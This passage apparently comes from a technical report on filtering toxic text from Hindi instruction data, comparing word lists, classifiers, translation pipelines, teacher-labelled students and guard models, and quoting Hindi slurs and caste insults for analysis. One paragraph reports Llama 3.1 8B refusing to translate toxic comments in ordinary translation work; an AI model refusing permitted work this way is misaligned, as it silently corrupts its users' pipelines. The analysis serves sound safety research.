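French, a high-resource language, came close to English. The average F1 was less than half the English score and not far above the 22.2% that labelling each comment by coin toss would get. Hindi, Kannada, Telugu, Maithili and Magahi were the five lowest-scoring languages in the sample the team plotted. The team suggests that their program didn't always split these scripts into words correctly, which would explain part of Hindi's low score.

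The translated test may also exaggerate the gap. Each translation kept its English label, even if the translation system had dropped the insult or replaced it with a milder word. The filter would then be marked wrong for passing a comment that was no longer toxic. The team acknowledges that translation can change toxicity, but it did not have labelled comments in all 200 languages.

They also tried filtering the data used to train translation models. They removed a pair of sentences only if one side had at least two more listed items than the other, so that the models could still learn to translate insults. They then compared models trained on unfiltered and filtered data. Translation quality is measured with chrF++, which scores how closely a translation matches a human one (higher is better).

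| Direction | Training pairs (millions) | Quality | Toxic items in translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Samoan | 7.3 → 3.8 | 48.7 → 49.4 | 33 → 22 |
| English to Sotho | 10.2 → 6.2 | 44.4 → 44.4 | 9 → 6 |
| English to Twi | 7.1 → 2.9 | 35.7 → 36.7 | 138 → 136 |
| English to Umbundu | 1.2 → 0.8 | 13.1 → 23.3 | 1 → 0 |
| English to Venetian | 8.1 → 3.8 | 37.7 → 40.6 | 14 → 22 |

For translation into English, quality rose for all five languages, and toxic items fell from 4 to 2 for Umbundu and stayed the same for the others. Over all ten directions, the total number of toxic items fell only from 208 to 197, or about 5%, and toxicity rose by more than half for Venetian.

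Even this result doesn't isolate the effect of the word lists, because the same pipeline also removed duplicates, sentences in the wrong language and pairs whose sides differed greatly in length. Those filters could explain most of the improvement in quality. The toxicity rule itself may have helped mainly by finding bad translations, since much of the potentially toxic text the team sampled came from pairs whose two sides didn't match.

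Applying this rule to instruction data would be a mistake because it would remove examples with this kind of imbalance, including toxic requests followed by polite refusals.

### When word lists are worth using

Word lists need little computing power, so a program can check millions of instruction pairs on an ordinary computer without running a language model on each one. They also don't need labelled examples, which is why Costa-jussà and colleagues could cover 200 languages when most had no toxicity dataset. A developer can see exactly which word caused a removal. If the filter wrongly flags Gandiva, adding one exception fixes the error everywhere, while a classifier that makes the same mistake may need new training data. Costa-jussà and colleagues also cite research showing that trained classifiers can wrongly associate the language of under-represented groups with toxicity. Their own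 lists could have a related bias, since almost all of them began as translations from mostly American English.

The main weakness of word lists is that they ignore context. Costa-jussà and colleagues note that their lists match Wikipedia articles on anatomy and sex, and they warn against assuming the lists are suitable for moderating content. Many insults are also ordinary words for animals or body parts. Replacing these with longer phrases helps, but the team found that the gains eventually shrink. Social media platforms have the same problem. In August 2026, according to unnamed officials in Business Standard's *Need a human touch* (2026), India's government asked Meta to keep human reviewers involved in takedowns. It reportedly cited a government post about extradited supporters of Khalistan, a proposed Sikh state, which Meta's systems had removed for containing "pro-Khalistan".

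False positives would also outnumber correct removals in the earlier invented set of 10,000 instruction pairs, of which 200 are harmful. At the average recall from the Jigsaw test and the average false positive rate of 2.6%, a one-item rule would remove about 46 harmful pairs and 255 harmless ones, for a precision of 15%. The English list would remove more harmful pairs, about 143, but also 647 harmless ones. Real instruction data would give different numbers, but automatically deleting every match looks hard to justify at these rates.

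A list is more useful for selecting pairs for a person or a slower model to check. In this example, the reviewer would check about 300 pairs instead of 10,000. The reviewer could restore the harmless ones, but the 154 harmful pairs that the list missed would stay in the data unless another method found them. Some of those might contain a slur that someone could add to the list. Others, like the polite answer that advises people to marry within their caste, would contain no offensive word to add.

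## How are toxicity classifiers built when labelled Hindi data are scarce?

A trained classifier scores the whole text, so it might separate uses of गधा that refer to a donkey from those that insult a person, which a word list can't do. Training one requires examples labelled as toxic or harmless. Developers who lack enough Hindi examples can train on another language, translate Hindi text into English, have a large language model write the labels, or assemble a dataset from Hindi posts and translated safety data.

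### From a text to a score

Toxicity classifiers often use an encoder, a language model that represents a text as vectors (lists of numbers) instead of continuing it. An encoder classifier scores a text in five steps:

1. Split the text into tokens.
2. Look up a starting vector for each token.
3. Update each vector in a series of layers, using the tokens before and after it. By the last layer, गधा has a different vector in a sentence about a farm than in an insult.
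4. Produce one vector $h$ for the whole text, often by taking the vector of a special token at the start.
5. Pass $h$ to a small final layer, the classification head, which calculates the score.

With two classes, the head usually computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $w$ and $b$ are parameters learned in training and $p$ is the estimated probability that the text is toxic. If $w \cdot h + b$ is 1.2, then $p$ is about 0.77. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would remove this text, and one with a threshold of 0.8 would keep it.

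Training lowers the loss over the labelled examples:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the label is "toxic" and 0 if it is "harmless". The loss depends on the label alone, so a classifier trained on wrong labels learns to repeat the mistakes.

An encoder pretrained on plentiful unlabelled Hindi text needs far fewer labelled examples than a model trained from scratch. Developers can then train the whole encoder on the labelled examples, or freeze it and train only the classification head. Freezing saves computing power, but the head can use only distinctions the encoder already makes.

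This design handles unusual spellings poorly because it splits them into unfamiliar tokens. Dan and colleagues note that the newer version of Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scoring service, works from characters instead of fixed tokens.

### Training on another language

Multilingual encoders such as mBERT and XLM-R were trained on text in about 100 languages. They often give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors, even in different languages. A developer can therefore train a classifier on labelled English text and run it on Hindi, hoping that Hindi insults have vectors close to those of English insults.

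In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) tested this idea for hate speech in 14 languages, using generative language models instead of encoders. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each language and tested every copy on all 14. The table gives some of the macro F1 scores on Hindi posts, out of 100, for two of Google's Gemma models.

| Training data | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 4 4B |
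|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 75 | 84 |
| Urdu | 82 | 84 |
| Bengali | 58 | 71 |
| English | 60 | 64 |
| German | 39 | 43 |
| None (prompted only) | 56 | 64 |

Training on 9,000 English posts barely helped. Gemma 4 then scored 64 on Hindi, the same as its instruction-tuned version with only a prompt. Training on Urdu worked far better. Urdu is closely related to Hindi and shares much of its everyday vocabulary, but is usually written in a different script.

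The Hindi test set had only 467 posts, so a gap of two or three points could be chance, but the 20-point gap between Urdu and English is too large to be chance. The Urdu training set was about twice the size of the Hindi one (4,171 posts), which may partly explain why Urdu matched or beat Hindi.

Adding more languages didn't always help. Bokaei and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B scored 85 on Hindi when fine-tuned on Hindi alone, 73 when fine-tuned on all 14 languages, and 90 when fine-tuned on Hindi, Urdu and Bengali. A model trained on only Urdu and Bengali scored 83, but the table with that result lists the Hindi-trained model's score as 80 instead of 85. It is therefore unclear whether the model trained without Hindi scored two points lower than the Hindi-trained model or three points higher.

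Explicit slurs and threats transferred best between languages, while sarcasm and historical references transferred worst. The paper also gives an example of a Hindi post that only the Urdu-trained model caught, in which the writer tells a friend that "we" can't help because there are still temples and mosques to build. The dataset labels the post as hate, but it reads more like a complaint about politicians' priorities. If the label is wrong, the test counted a false positive as a success.

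### Translating into English first

A developer can also translate each Hindi text into English and run an English classifier on the result, which requires no Hindi labels. *Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with direct classification in 17 languages, using ten datasets written and labelled by people. It combined five translation systems with existing toxicity classifiers, mostly encoder-based, and also tested a language model as a judge.

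They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing, and it does not require choosing a threshold.

In one comparison, the best translation pipeline beat the best direct classifier in 13 of 16 languages when the classifier hadn't been trained on data similar to the test set. Seven languages had a classifier that was trained on such data, and translation beat it in only three of them.

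| Language | Best direct classifier (AUC) | Best translation pipeline (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Portuguese | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Spanish | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Arabic | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Hindi | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Telugu | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Kannada | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Tamil | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Malayalam | 0.38 | 0.45 |

Hindi was one of the three exceptions, but its scores are hard to trust. An AUC below 0.5 means that harmless comments tended to score higher than toxic ones. This happened in all five Indian languages, whose test sets all came from one dataset, MACD. A fault in how the team processed that data seems more likely than a separate failure in each language.

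Reversed labels would explain the pattern, though this is only a guess because the paper doesn't discuss the low scores. If the labels were reversed, a good classifier would get a very low AUC, and choosing the highest AUC would select a classifier close to chance. The direct classifier chosen as best for Hindi was a multilingual model trained on the Jigsaw comments, even though the team had also tested one built to support Hindi.

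The study therefore provides no usable evidence about translation for Hindi. Its general result is better supported. Translation performed best in nine of the ten languages that remain after excluding Hebrew and the Indian languages, which all scored below 0.5.

Language models used as translators can also refuse to translate toxic comments. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes did this, so the English classifier received a polite refusal instead of the comment. A filter that scored the refusal would probably keep the toxic text. Bell and colleagues lowered the refusal rate in every language by fine-tuning Llama on translation examples. A developer could also search the translations for refusals and send the original texts to a reviewer.

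Even a completed translation can lose an insult. Hindi has three common words for "you": तू (intimate or rude), तुम (familiar) and आप (polite). Addressing a stranger as तू can make a sentence insulting, but all three words become "you" in English. Caste names used as insults are another likely problem, since an English classifier may treat them as ordinary names.

### Having a large model write the labels

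A developer can have a large language model label a sample of texts and then train a small classifier on those labels, instead of translating every text. The small model (the student) needs much less compute than the large one (the teacher) to run on millions of documents.

Fatimah and colleagues did this to filter the web text for LilMoo, their Hindi model with about 0.6 billion parameters. Their teacher model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, rated 320,000 randomly chosen documents on the five-level toxicity scale described earlier. Level 2 covers slight rudeness and "subtle negative sentiment".

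The rating prompt is in English and requires a single number without an explanation. It has no Hindi examples and doesn't mention caste or religion, although the top two levels cover hate speech and severe discrimination. The line that introduces each document begins with the Portuguese word "Texto", probably because the same project also builds Portuguese models. The Portuguese word is unlikely to have changed many ratings, but it suggests that the team did little to adapt the prompt to India.

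The team then trained student models on two frozen encoders, HindRoBERTa and IndicBERT. HindRoBERTa did slightly better on the five levels, with a macro F1 of 0.47 against 0.44, so the team used it for the whole corpus. Its accuracy was 70%, slightly below the roughly 71% that would result from giving every document a 1.

The documentation for Polygl0t's *hindi-roberta Toxicity Classifier*, the released version of this student, includes a full table of its ratings against the teacher's. The team separated documents with a 4 or 5 from the main corpus, so those columns can be combined to show what the filter would have done on the test set:

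| Qwen's rating | Documents | Student keeps (1–3) | Student removes (4–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,268 | 14,261 | 7 |
| 2 | 2,726 | 2,716 | 10 |
| 3 | 1,931 | 1,922 | 9 |
| 4 | 688 | 571 | 117 |
| 5 | 320 | 129 | 191 |

Measured against Qwen's ratings, the filter has a precision of 92% but a recall of only 31%, removing 308 of the 1,008 documents that Qwen rated 4 or 5. If the same rates held for the whole corpus, the team set aside roughly 499,000 documents, but about a million others that Qwen would have rated 4 or 5 would have stayed in the training data.

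At the cutoff Fatimah and colleagues used for the corpus, this filter is about 96% accurate, while a filter that removed nothing would be 95% accurate. The 89.57% accuracy mentioned earlier is for a different cutoff. They say they counted ratings above 3 as toxic, but the table gives 89.57% only if ratings of 3 also count.

The design of the student probably explains some of the misses. It predicts a single continuous score and then rounds it. Since over 70% of the documents were at level 1, low predictions were usually accurate, and the student often gave a 3 to documents that Qwen had rated 4. Its input was also limited to 512 tokens. Documents in the main corpus average about 1,090 tokens, so the student would have missed an insult in the second half of a typical page. This is less of a problem for fine-tuning data because instruction pairs are often shorter.

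Removing every document the student rated 3 or above would have caught 69% of the documents Qwen rated 4 or 5, but it would have removed 1,725 test documents instead of 334. The student gives a continuous score before rounding, so a developer could choose a threshold between these two.

Agreement with Qwen puts only loose limits on the student's true accuracy. Suppose that the teacher is correct on a share $a$ of texts, that the student agrees with it on a share $g$, and that on a share $d$ the teacher is wrong and the student disagrees. With two classes, the student's true accuracy is

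$$\text{accuracy} = a + g - 1 + 2d$$

If the teacher is right 85% of the time and the student agrees with it 90% of the time, the student's accuracy could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. It would be 95% if the student were right every time they disagreed. But the student learned from the teacher's labels, so it is likely to repeat many of the teacher's mistakes and correct few of them.

The 700 documents that the student missed could therefore include some that Qwen had rated too harshly. To find out, Hindi speakers would have to label a sample without seeing either rating, and the paper doesn't describe such a check. PARAM-1's developers have the same problem with the language model they used to rate instruction data.

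### Building a Hindi safety dataset

The most direct solution is to collect real Hindi posts and label them. For *UnityAI-Guard* (2025), Beniwal, Venkat and colleagues gathered posts in six Indian languages from news channels, keyword searches and licensed sources. The Hindi part has 72,164 training texts, 39,691 of them toxic, and a test set of 2,500 toxic and 2,500 neutral texts. A text counted as toxic if it fell into any of the 14 harm categories used by Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard 3.

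They fine-tuned three models on the data. The Hindi results, in percent, show how much the labelled examples helped:

| Model | F1 before fine-tuning | Precision after | Recall after | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 64.2 | 83.0 | 82.0 | 82.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 31.9 | 83.8 | 84.2 | 84.0 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 73.6 | 90.3 | 82.1 | 86.0 |

mBERT, an encoder, came within four points of the much larger Aya model. For a filter that has to check millions of texts, the encoder could be the better choice.

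The test set exaggerates how precise such a filter would be, because half of its texts are toxic. The Aya model wrongly flagged about 9% of the neutral texts. In the earlier invented set of 10,000 instruction pairs, 200 of them harmful, a filter with the same error rates would remove 164 harmful pairs and about 860 harmless ones, so its precision would drop from 90% on the test set to 16%.

The training labels may also be unreliable. Two student volunteers per language manually inspected only the test set. Beniwal and colleagues automatically labelled texts as toxic if they contained certain words. This rule would label a news report as toxic for quoting a slur, and the classifier would learn to make the same mistake. If they also used the rule to label the test set, such mistakes would count as correct answers.

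A preprint by Beniwal and colleagues included a seventh language, Gujarati, which the published version leaves out. The F1 scores for Gujarati were between 99% and 100%. Scores that high suggest that the toxic and neutral texts could be told apart by something other than meaning, such as their source. The Hindi scores are much lower, so this problem is less likely in the Hindi data.

Translating an existing safety dataset is faster than collecting posts. *IndicGuard* uses Google Translate to extend NVIDIA's Nemotron safety dataset to ten Indian languages, with 25,007 training and 1,964 test examples in each. The examples of general harms and of attempts to trick a model into unsafe answers were originally in English. Those about caste, religion and social identity were already in Hindi, which gives Hindi an advantage over the other nine languages.

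The team fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to read a conversation and write out whether the request is safe, whether the response is safe and which of 23 harm categories apply. Because the request and response have separate labels, a developer can keep conversations in which an unsafe request is refused.

On Hindi requests, the model reached an F1 of 0.87 for general harms, 0.93 for attempted tricks and 0.85 for culturally specific harms. Its overall score was 0.89 for both Hindi and English requests. The 0.84 given earlier comes from a different set of scores in the same paper.

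### Copying labels onto translations

That near tie between Hindi and English is weaker evidence than it appears, because the team kept the source dataset's labels unchanged after translation. They describe consistency checks on the translated examples but don't report how many labels were wrong or had to be dropped.

As with the translated Jigsaw comments, translation can remove the insult from a sentence that is still labelled "unsafe". A classifier trained on that sentence may learn to flag the mild word that replaced a slur. Translation can also make a neutral sentence rude, perhaps by turning "you" into तू, while the label stays "safe". If a language model does the translating and refuses, its refusal gets labelled "unsafe". A filter trained on such examples could remove the refusals that safety training depends on.

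A test set made in the same way can't reveal these mistakes. Suppose that translation makes 100 out of 1,000 toxic test sentences harmless, but all 1,000 keep their toxic label. A perfect Hindi classifier would flag only the 900 that are still toxic, for a recall of 90%, while a worse one that had learned to flag the harmless sentences too could get 100%. To tell which classifier is better, someone has to read the Hindi sentences and label them again.

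This also weakens the finding that *IndicGuard* works almost as well in Hindi as in English. The result shows that the model can recover the source labels from a translation, but not whether Hindi speakers would agree with those labels.

The paper's claim that the model never flags safe requests that merely sound dangerous has even weaker support. It is based on XSTest, a benchmark of safe and unsafe prompts, on which the paper reports accuracy of 100% for safe prompts, 58.57% for unsafe ones and 58.67% overall. Those figures are consistent only if about one prompt in 400 was safe, which is far too few to establish a false positive rate of zero.

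### Multilingual guard models

Some newer guard models cover many languages, so a developer can use them on Hindi without training a classifier. PolyGuard covers 17 languages, including Hindi, and its developers trained it on collected and translated conversations. If they copied the original labels onto the translations, PolyGuard could have the same faults as a classifier trained on *IndicGuard*'s data.

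Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has one version that labels finished text and another that scores a response token by token as a model writes it. To train the token-by-token version, its developers needed to know where each unsafe response first became unsafe. They had a model continue the response from every possible stopping point, scored the continuations with the version for finished text, and looked for the earliest point from which most continuations were unsafe. A language model then confirmed the choice. As with LilMoo's filter, these labels come from a teacher model.

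*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) introduced a smaller competing model in November 2026. Its multilingual version has 0.8 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.06 million labelled conversations from PolyGuard's training collection. On PolyGuard's test of responses, it scored an F1 of 83.1, against 78.1 for the best Qwen3Guard model. Training on data from the same project as the test probably helped.

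Results on a single benchmark can be a poor guide to how well a classifier works. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard scored 0.84 on PolyGuard's test but only 0.52 on RTP-LX. People rewrote the RTP-LX prompts for each language instead of relying on direct translation, and native speakers labelled them. These scores are averages over many languages, so the drop for Hindi could be larger or smaller.

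Lenin and colleagues also found that an early English version of their model based its judgements mostly on the request rather than the response, which is a problem for filtering instruction data. When tested on pairs of responses to the same request, one safe and one unsafe, it judged both correctly in only 13.9% of the pairs. In its training data, 98% of the unsafe responses were harmful from the first word, so training did little to make it use the rest of the response.

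Used as a filter, such a model would remove a refusal because the request was toxic. The team corrected the English version by training it on 106,043 additional responses, about half of them safe, designed to address its mistakes. Its average F1 on six English tests rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and its false positives fell by 38%. They trained the multilingual version on PolyGuard's collection instead. A developer could check the multilingual version for the same fault in Hindi by pairing each of a few hundred toxic Hindi requests with a refusal and a harmful answer.

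## Why do classifiers misread ambiguous Hindi words?

Many Hindi insults are also everyday words, so a classifier has to use context to tell which meaning is intended. A classifier trained on social media can easily get this wrong in textbooks, legal documents or sports reports, where the harmless use is far more common. The evidence points to training data as a cause at least as strongly as to the ambiguity of Hindi itself, which Pundalik and colleagues blame.

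### Extra meanings, insults and group names

Some words have an offensive meaning as well as a harmless one. छक्का (*chhakka*) is a six in cricket, as in विराट ने छक्का मारा ("Virat hit a six"), and also a slur for transgender people and effeminate men. Its plural appears in a harmless idiom for defeating someone thoroughly, as in रानी ने अंग्रेज़ों के छक्के छुड़ा दिए ("the queen routed the British"). भक्त (*bhakt*) is a religious devotee, but on Indian social media it is also a taunt for supporters of Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

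Other words keep their ordinary meaning and become insults when a speaker applies them to the wrong person. साला (*sala*) is a wife's brother. Calling an unrelated man साला is abusive because it implies that the speaker has slept with his sister. Friends also use the word as a mild oath, as in साला, क्या मैच था! ("damn, what a match!"). The family meaning often comes up in reasoning puzzles in Indian competitive exams, where a candidate might have to work out that the साला of Sita's husband is Sita's brother. PARAM-1's developers turned exam preparation books into instruction pairs, so their data may well contain such puzzles.

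Names of castes and religious groups usually mean the same thing in hateful and harmless text. मुसलमान (*musalman*, "Muslim") refers to the same people in a census report and in a call to attack them. Some caste names are also insults. चमार (*Chamar*) is the official name of a caste that upper-caste Hindus long treated as untouchable, and people from other castes use it as an insult.

Better word matching doesn't help with any of these, because the word is in the text, unlike the vulgar word that a crude filter finds inside *Gandiva*. A classifier can usually interpret छक्का if it recognises the topic. To interpret साला, it has to identify who is talking about whom. For a group name, it has to identify what the writer is claiming about the group.

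### What a classifier learns from social media

During training, a classifier learns how strongly each word predicts the "toxic" label. Suppose 1,000 training posts contain छक्का and 900 of them are abusive. Using that word alone, the classifier can give all 1,000 posts a score of 0.9, which makes its average loss on them 0.33, compared with 0.69 if it gave them all 0.5. Learning to recognise the 100 harmless posts would lower the loss further, but they may be too few and too varied for the classifier to learn much from them.

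A developer then runs this classifier on instruction data, where another 1,000 items contain the word. Only 10 are abusive, and the rest are about cricket or history. If the classifier relies on the word alone, it gives every item 0.9 and the filter removes them all:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{10}{1{,}000} = 1\%$$

The same classifier has a precision of 90% on posts like those it was trained on. Its recall is 100% in both cases, so a developer who checked only recall wouldn't notice the problem.

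Even a classifier that uses context can have low precision, because so few of the items are abusive. If it caught 9 of the 10 abusive items and wrongly flagged only 10% of the other 990, its precision would be about 8%.

The scores themselves also become misleading. Assume, generously, that abusive items look the same in both datasets and that harmless items do too, so that only their proportions differ. If the scores were accurate for the posts, Bayes' rule gives the correct odds that an instruction item is abusive:

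$$\text{odds}_{\text{instruction}} = \text{odds}_{\text{posts}} \times \frac{10/990}{900/100} = \frac{\text{odds}_{\text{posts}}}{891}$$

A score of 0.99 means the odds that a post is abusive are 99 to 1. For an instruction item, the same score means odds of 99 to 891, or a 10% chance. An instruction item is more likely to be abusive than harmless only if its score is above about 0.999.

The assumption probably doesn't hold, because harmless uses also differ from each other. The 100 harmless posts might be from cricket fans celebrating, and those read very differently from a textbook account of a battle. Dan and colleagues warn that toxicity filters can misclassify culturally specific idioms, and a classifier might never have seen an idiom like the one in the "routed the British" sentence in training. A developer can raise the threshold to correct for different proportions, but not for text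 the classifier hasn't learned to interpret.

Automatic labels can make the problem worse. *UnityAI-Guard* labelled its training texts by searching for certain words, so its classifiers had no harmless examples of those words to learn from.

Group names cause a similar problem because researchers often find hateful posts by searching for those names or related terms. One widely used Italian dataset focuses on hatred of immigrants, Muslims and Roma people. A classifier trained on it will learn from many hostile posts about Muslims and perhaps few ordinary ones, such as a post about a Muslim family opening a bakery.

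A classifier trained on social media would struggle with many of the texts in PARAM-1's instruction data, but it is unclear whether Pundalik and colleagues trained their unnamed classifiers that way.

### Testing classifiers on harmless statements

A test set from the same source as the training data doesn't reveal these mistakes. Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) instead wrote short statements in ten languages for *Multilingual HateCheck* and grouped them into tests that each check one skill, such as recognising a threat or not flagging a neutral mention of a group. They counted a statement as hateful only if it abused a protected group, or a person for belonging to one.

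The Hindi part has 27 tests and roughly 3,570 statements. A native speaker with experience in hate speech research adapted them from an earlier English set, mostly by writing templates and filling in the names of groups. The seven groups include Muslims, lower-caste people and people from North-East India. Three annotators then checked each statement, and at least two disagreed with the original label for 4.9% of the statements. The team kept these statements because its experts attributed most of the disagreements across the ten languages to annotators misapplying the guidelines.

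Some disagreement may be unavoidable. One Hindi statement, *logo ko kinnar bulana bilkul theek nahi hai*, means "it is not at all right to call people *kinnar*". The test treats it as a harmless objection to a slur. But many Indians consider *kinnar* a respectful word for hijras, a South Asian transgender community, and some of them might find the objection insulting.

Röttger and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual encoder on hate speech data in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, then tested it. The training data included no labelled examples in Hindi or German, so German is the fairer comparison for Hindi. The table shows the percentage of harmless statements that the classifier wrongly labelled as hateful.

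| Type of harmless statement | Hindi | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral statement that names a group | 50.7 | 32.1 | 16.4 |
| Positive statement that names a group | 60.0 | 41.0 | 18.6 |
| Swearing that isn't hateful | 43.0 | 9.0 | 21.0 |
| Negated hateful statement | 90.0 | 71.4 | 66.4 |
| Quotes hate in order to condemn it | 82.9 | 68.4 | 62.1 |
| Condemns hate by referring to it directly | 86.3 | 65.2 | 68.3 |

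The classifier flagged 60% of the positive Hindi statements about protected groups but missed 36% of the hateful statements that used a slur, so changing the threshold can't fix both errors.

It also classified 85% of implied hate in Hindi correctly, a higher share than in any of the other nine languages. This probably reflects over-flagging rather than an especially good understanding of Hindi insinuation, because a classifier that flags too much catches more hate of every kind. Its F1 score for hateful Hindi statements was 78.5%, lower than the score of about 82% it would have got by labelling everything as hateful, since roughly 70% of the statements are hateful.

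The errors on condemnations of hate matter most for instruction data, because a good refusal may also quote hate to condemn it, for example by repeating a caste insult from the request and explaining why it is wrong. If this classifier misread such refusals at the same rate, a filter built on it would remove about eight in ten of them.

The figure for swearing is harder to interpret because the test counts it as an error when a filter removes obscene language that isn't hateful. Some developers want a toxicity filter to remove such language.

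These results are from 2022 and from a classifier with no Hindi labels, so they don't give the error rate of a current filter. They also don't cover words like छक्का. The English set had tests for harmless words that look like slurs and for slurs that communities have reclaimed, but the team dropped both because most of the other languages had no direct equivalents. The Hindi statements are also in Latin letters, so some of the mistakes may come from the spelling, and the test can't separate those from mistakes about meaning.

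### Later models

Gala and colleagues reported that Airavata, their Hindi instruction-tuned model, was 70.24% accurate on this kind of test when given only instructions, and 70.25% when also given five worked examples. Its base model scored 70.15% in both settings. Llama 2, given English translations, scored 70.24% in both.

The most likely reason the three set-ups agree this closely is that all of them labelled almost every statement hateful, which would be right about 70% of the time. They are quite different, so they are unlikely to have agreed through similar judgement. Labelling almost everything hateful would also explain why Airavata was more accurate on translated ToxiGen statements, at about 79%, than on openly expressed hate, a result that surprised Gala and colleagues. The explanation isn't certain, because they call the test *Multilingual HateCheck* but cite a different Hindi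 test set as its source. If it is correct, a filter based on Airavata's answers would remove nearly all the harmless statements too.

*SEAHateCheck* (2026) extends the method to newer models and includes Tamil, though not Hindi. When a hateful Tamil statement used a slur, Gemini recognised it as hateful 75% of the time, o3 25% of the time and DeepSeek never. The scores are all multiples of an eighth, which suggests there were only about eight such statements, so the exact percentages are unreliable. o3 did recognise 92% of hateful Tamil statements that used general profanity, so its trouble seems to have been with the slurs rather than with Tamil as a whole.

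### Is Hindi more ambiguous than English?

One way to check Pundalik and colleagues' claim of "higher lexical ambiguity" in Hindi is to count the words that have more than one meaning in a WordNet, a database that groups words by sense. *Synset Ranking of Hindi WordNet* (Bhingardive, Shukla and colleagues, 2016) gives the counts for Hindi, and openSUSE's documentation page *wnstats* gives them for version 3.0 of the English WordNet.

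| Part of speech | Hindi words with several senses | English words with several senses |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 16,516 of 78,837 (20.9%) | 15,935 of 117,798 (13.5%) |
| Verbs | 1,538 of 4,816 (31.9%) | 5,252 of 11,529 (45.6%) |
| Adjectives | 3,575 of 18,792 (19.0%) | 4,976 of 21,479 (23.2%) |
| Adverbs | 218 of 1,936 (11.3%) | 733 of 4,481 (16.4%) |
| All | 21,847 of 104,381 (20.9%) | 26,896 of 155,287 (17.3%) |

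Overall, Hindi looks slightly more ambiguous than English, but only because nouns make up most of both databases and a larger share of them are ambiguous in Hindi. For verbs, adjectives and adverbs, the share is larger in English. Since many insults are nouns, this gives Pundalik and colleagues some support.

The difference in nouns may come from how people built the databases. The English WordNet has many technical terms, names and multi-word phrases, most of which have a single sense and so lower the English percentage. Different editors could also produce different percentages for the same language, because they decide how finely to divide a word's meanings. While ranking the Hindi senses by how common they were, Bhingardive and colleagues merged some that overlapped and added others that were missing.

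Even perfect counts would measure the wrong thing. A word like "bank" can have many senses without ever troubling a toxicity filter, while मुसलमान causes trouble with only one. A WordNet also gives a rare word as much weight as a common one. A more useful measure would take a list $L$ of words that a filter is likely to react to and calculate

$$A = \frac{\sum_{w \in L} h_w}{\sum_{w \in L} n_w}$$

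where $n_w$ is the number of times the word $w$ appears in a dataset and $h_w$ is the number of those uses that are harmless. In the invented example, छक्का alone would give $A = 0.10$ for the social media posts and $A = 0.99$ for the instruction data. The language and the word are the same in both, so ambiguity in this sense depends heavily on the dataset. To support their claim, Pundalik and colleagues would need to show that $A$ is higher for the Hindi half of their data than for the English half. They could estimate it by having speakers of each language check a few hundred uses.

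Research on word-sense disambiguation, the task of choosing the right sense of a word in a sentence, also leaves this question open. Bhingardive and colleagues tested a method that ignores the sentence and always picks the sense their experts had ranked as most common. It reached an F1 of 60% on health texts, 66% on tourism and 55% on news. An automatic method that used the context scored lower on both health (just under 60%) and tourism (60%).

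English systems also struggled to use context at the time, so those results don't show that context is harder to use in Hindi. Bhingardive and colleagues note that only 5 of 26 systems in one English competition beat the equivalent method. The Hindi and English results both predate the encoders that developers now use, which are better at interpreting words in context.

The Hindi study shows that the most common senses of words vary between places. The word अकैडमी ("academy") is a loan from English, but the sense that the English WordNet lists first is hardly used in India. Common senses may also differ between subjects, since the simple method scored lower on news than on tourism, although news might just contain more words that are hard to classify. A toxicity classifier trained on social media has the same problem when it is used on textbooks.

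### Have classifiers seen too little Hindi?

A shortage of Hindi training data could cause many of the same errors even if Hindi is not unusually ambiguous. A classifier trained on too little text in a language can't make good use of context, so it relies on individual words.

The results from *Multilingual HateCheck* fit this explanation fairly well. The classifier's macro F1 was 58.1% in Hindi and 59.4% in Arabic, its two worst languages, and 71.5% in Mandarin, its best. Mandarin is no closer than Hindi to the Spanish, Italian and Portuguese used for fine-tuning. Röttger and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have done better in Mandarin because its encoder's pretraining text contained more of it than of Hindi or Arabic. They caution that the statements aren't exact translations, so small differences between languages may not mean much.

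Many of the Hindi errors didn't involve ambiguous words. *Aurat* ("woman"), which the test uses in a plural form, is no more ambiguous than its English equivalent. In all ten languages, the classifier also did badly on negated hate, where the difficulty comes from the sentence rather than the meaning of one word.

Pundalik and colleagues measured how many tokens different models use for an average word. Qwen's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, used 4.66 for a Hindi word and 1.36 for an English one, while Llama's used 2.65 and 1.35. Tokenizers tend to keep common words whole and split rare ones, so the Hindi figures suggest that little of the text used to build these tokenizers was Hindi. A short fragment can belong to many unrelated words, so the model has to combine fragments to distinguish a cricket term from a slur. PARAM-1's developers used a Qwen model to score the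 quality of their instruction pairs.

Too little Hindi training data does not seem to be the only problem, because adding labelled Hindi examples doesn't always help. It often helps when the test posts resemble the training posts, as Gemma 4's gains from fine-tuning on Hindi showed. But Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022) found in *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages* that extra examples can also make performance worse. They trained a multilingual encoder on 20,000 English examples, then on different numbers of Hindi tweets, and measured its macro F1 on other tweets from the same dataset and on the Hindi HateCheck statements.

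| Hindi tweets used in training | Other tweets from the same dataset | Hindi HateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 200 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 2,000 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

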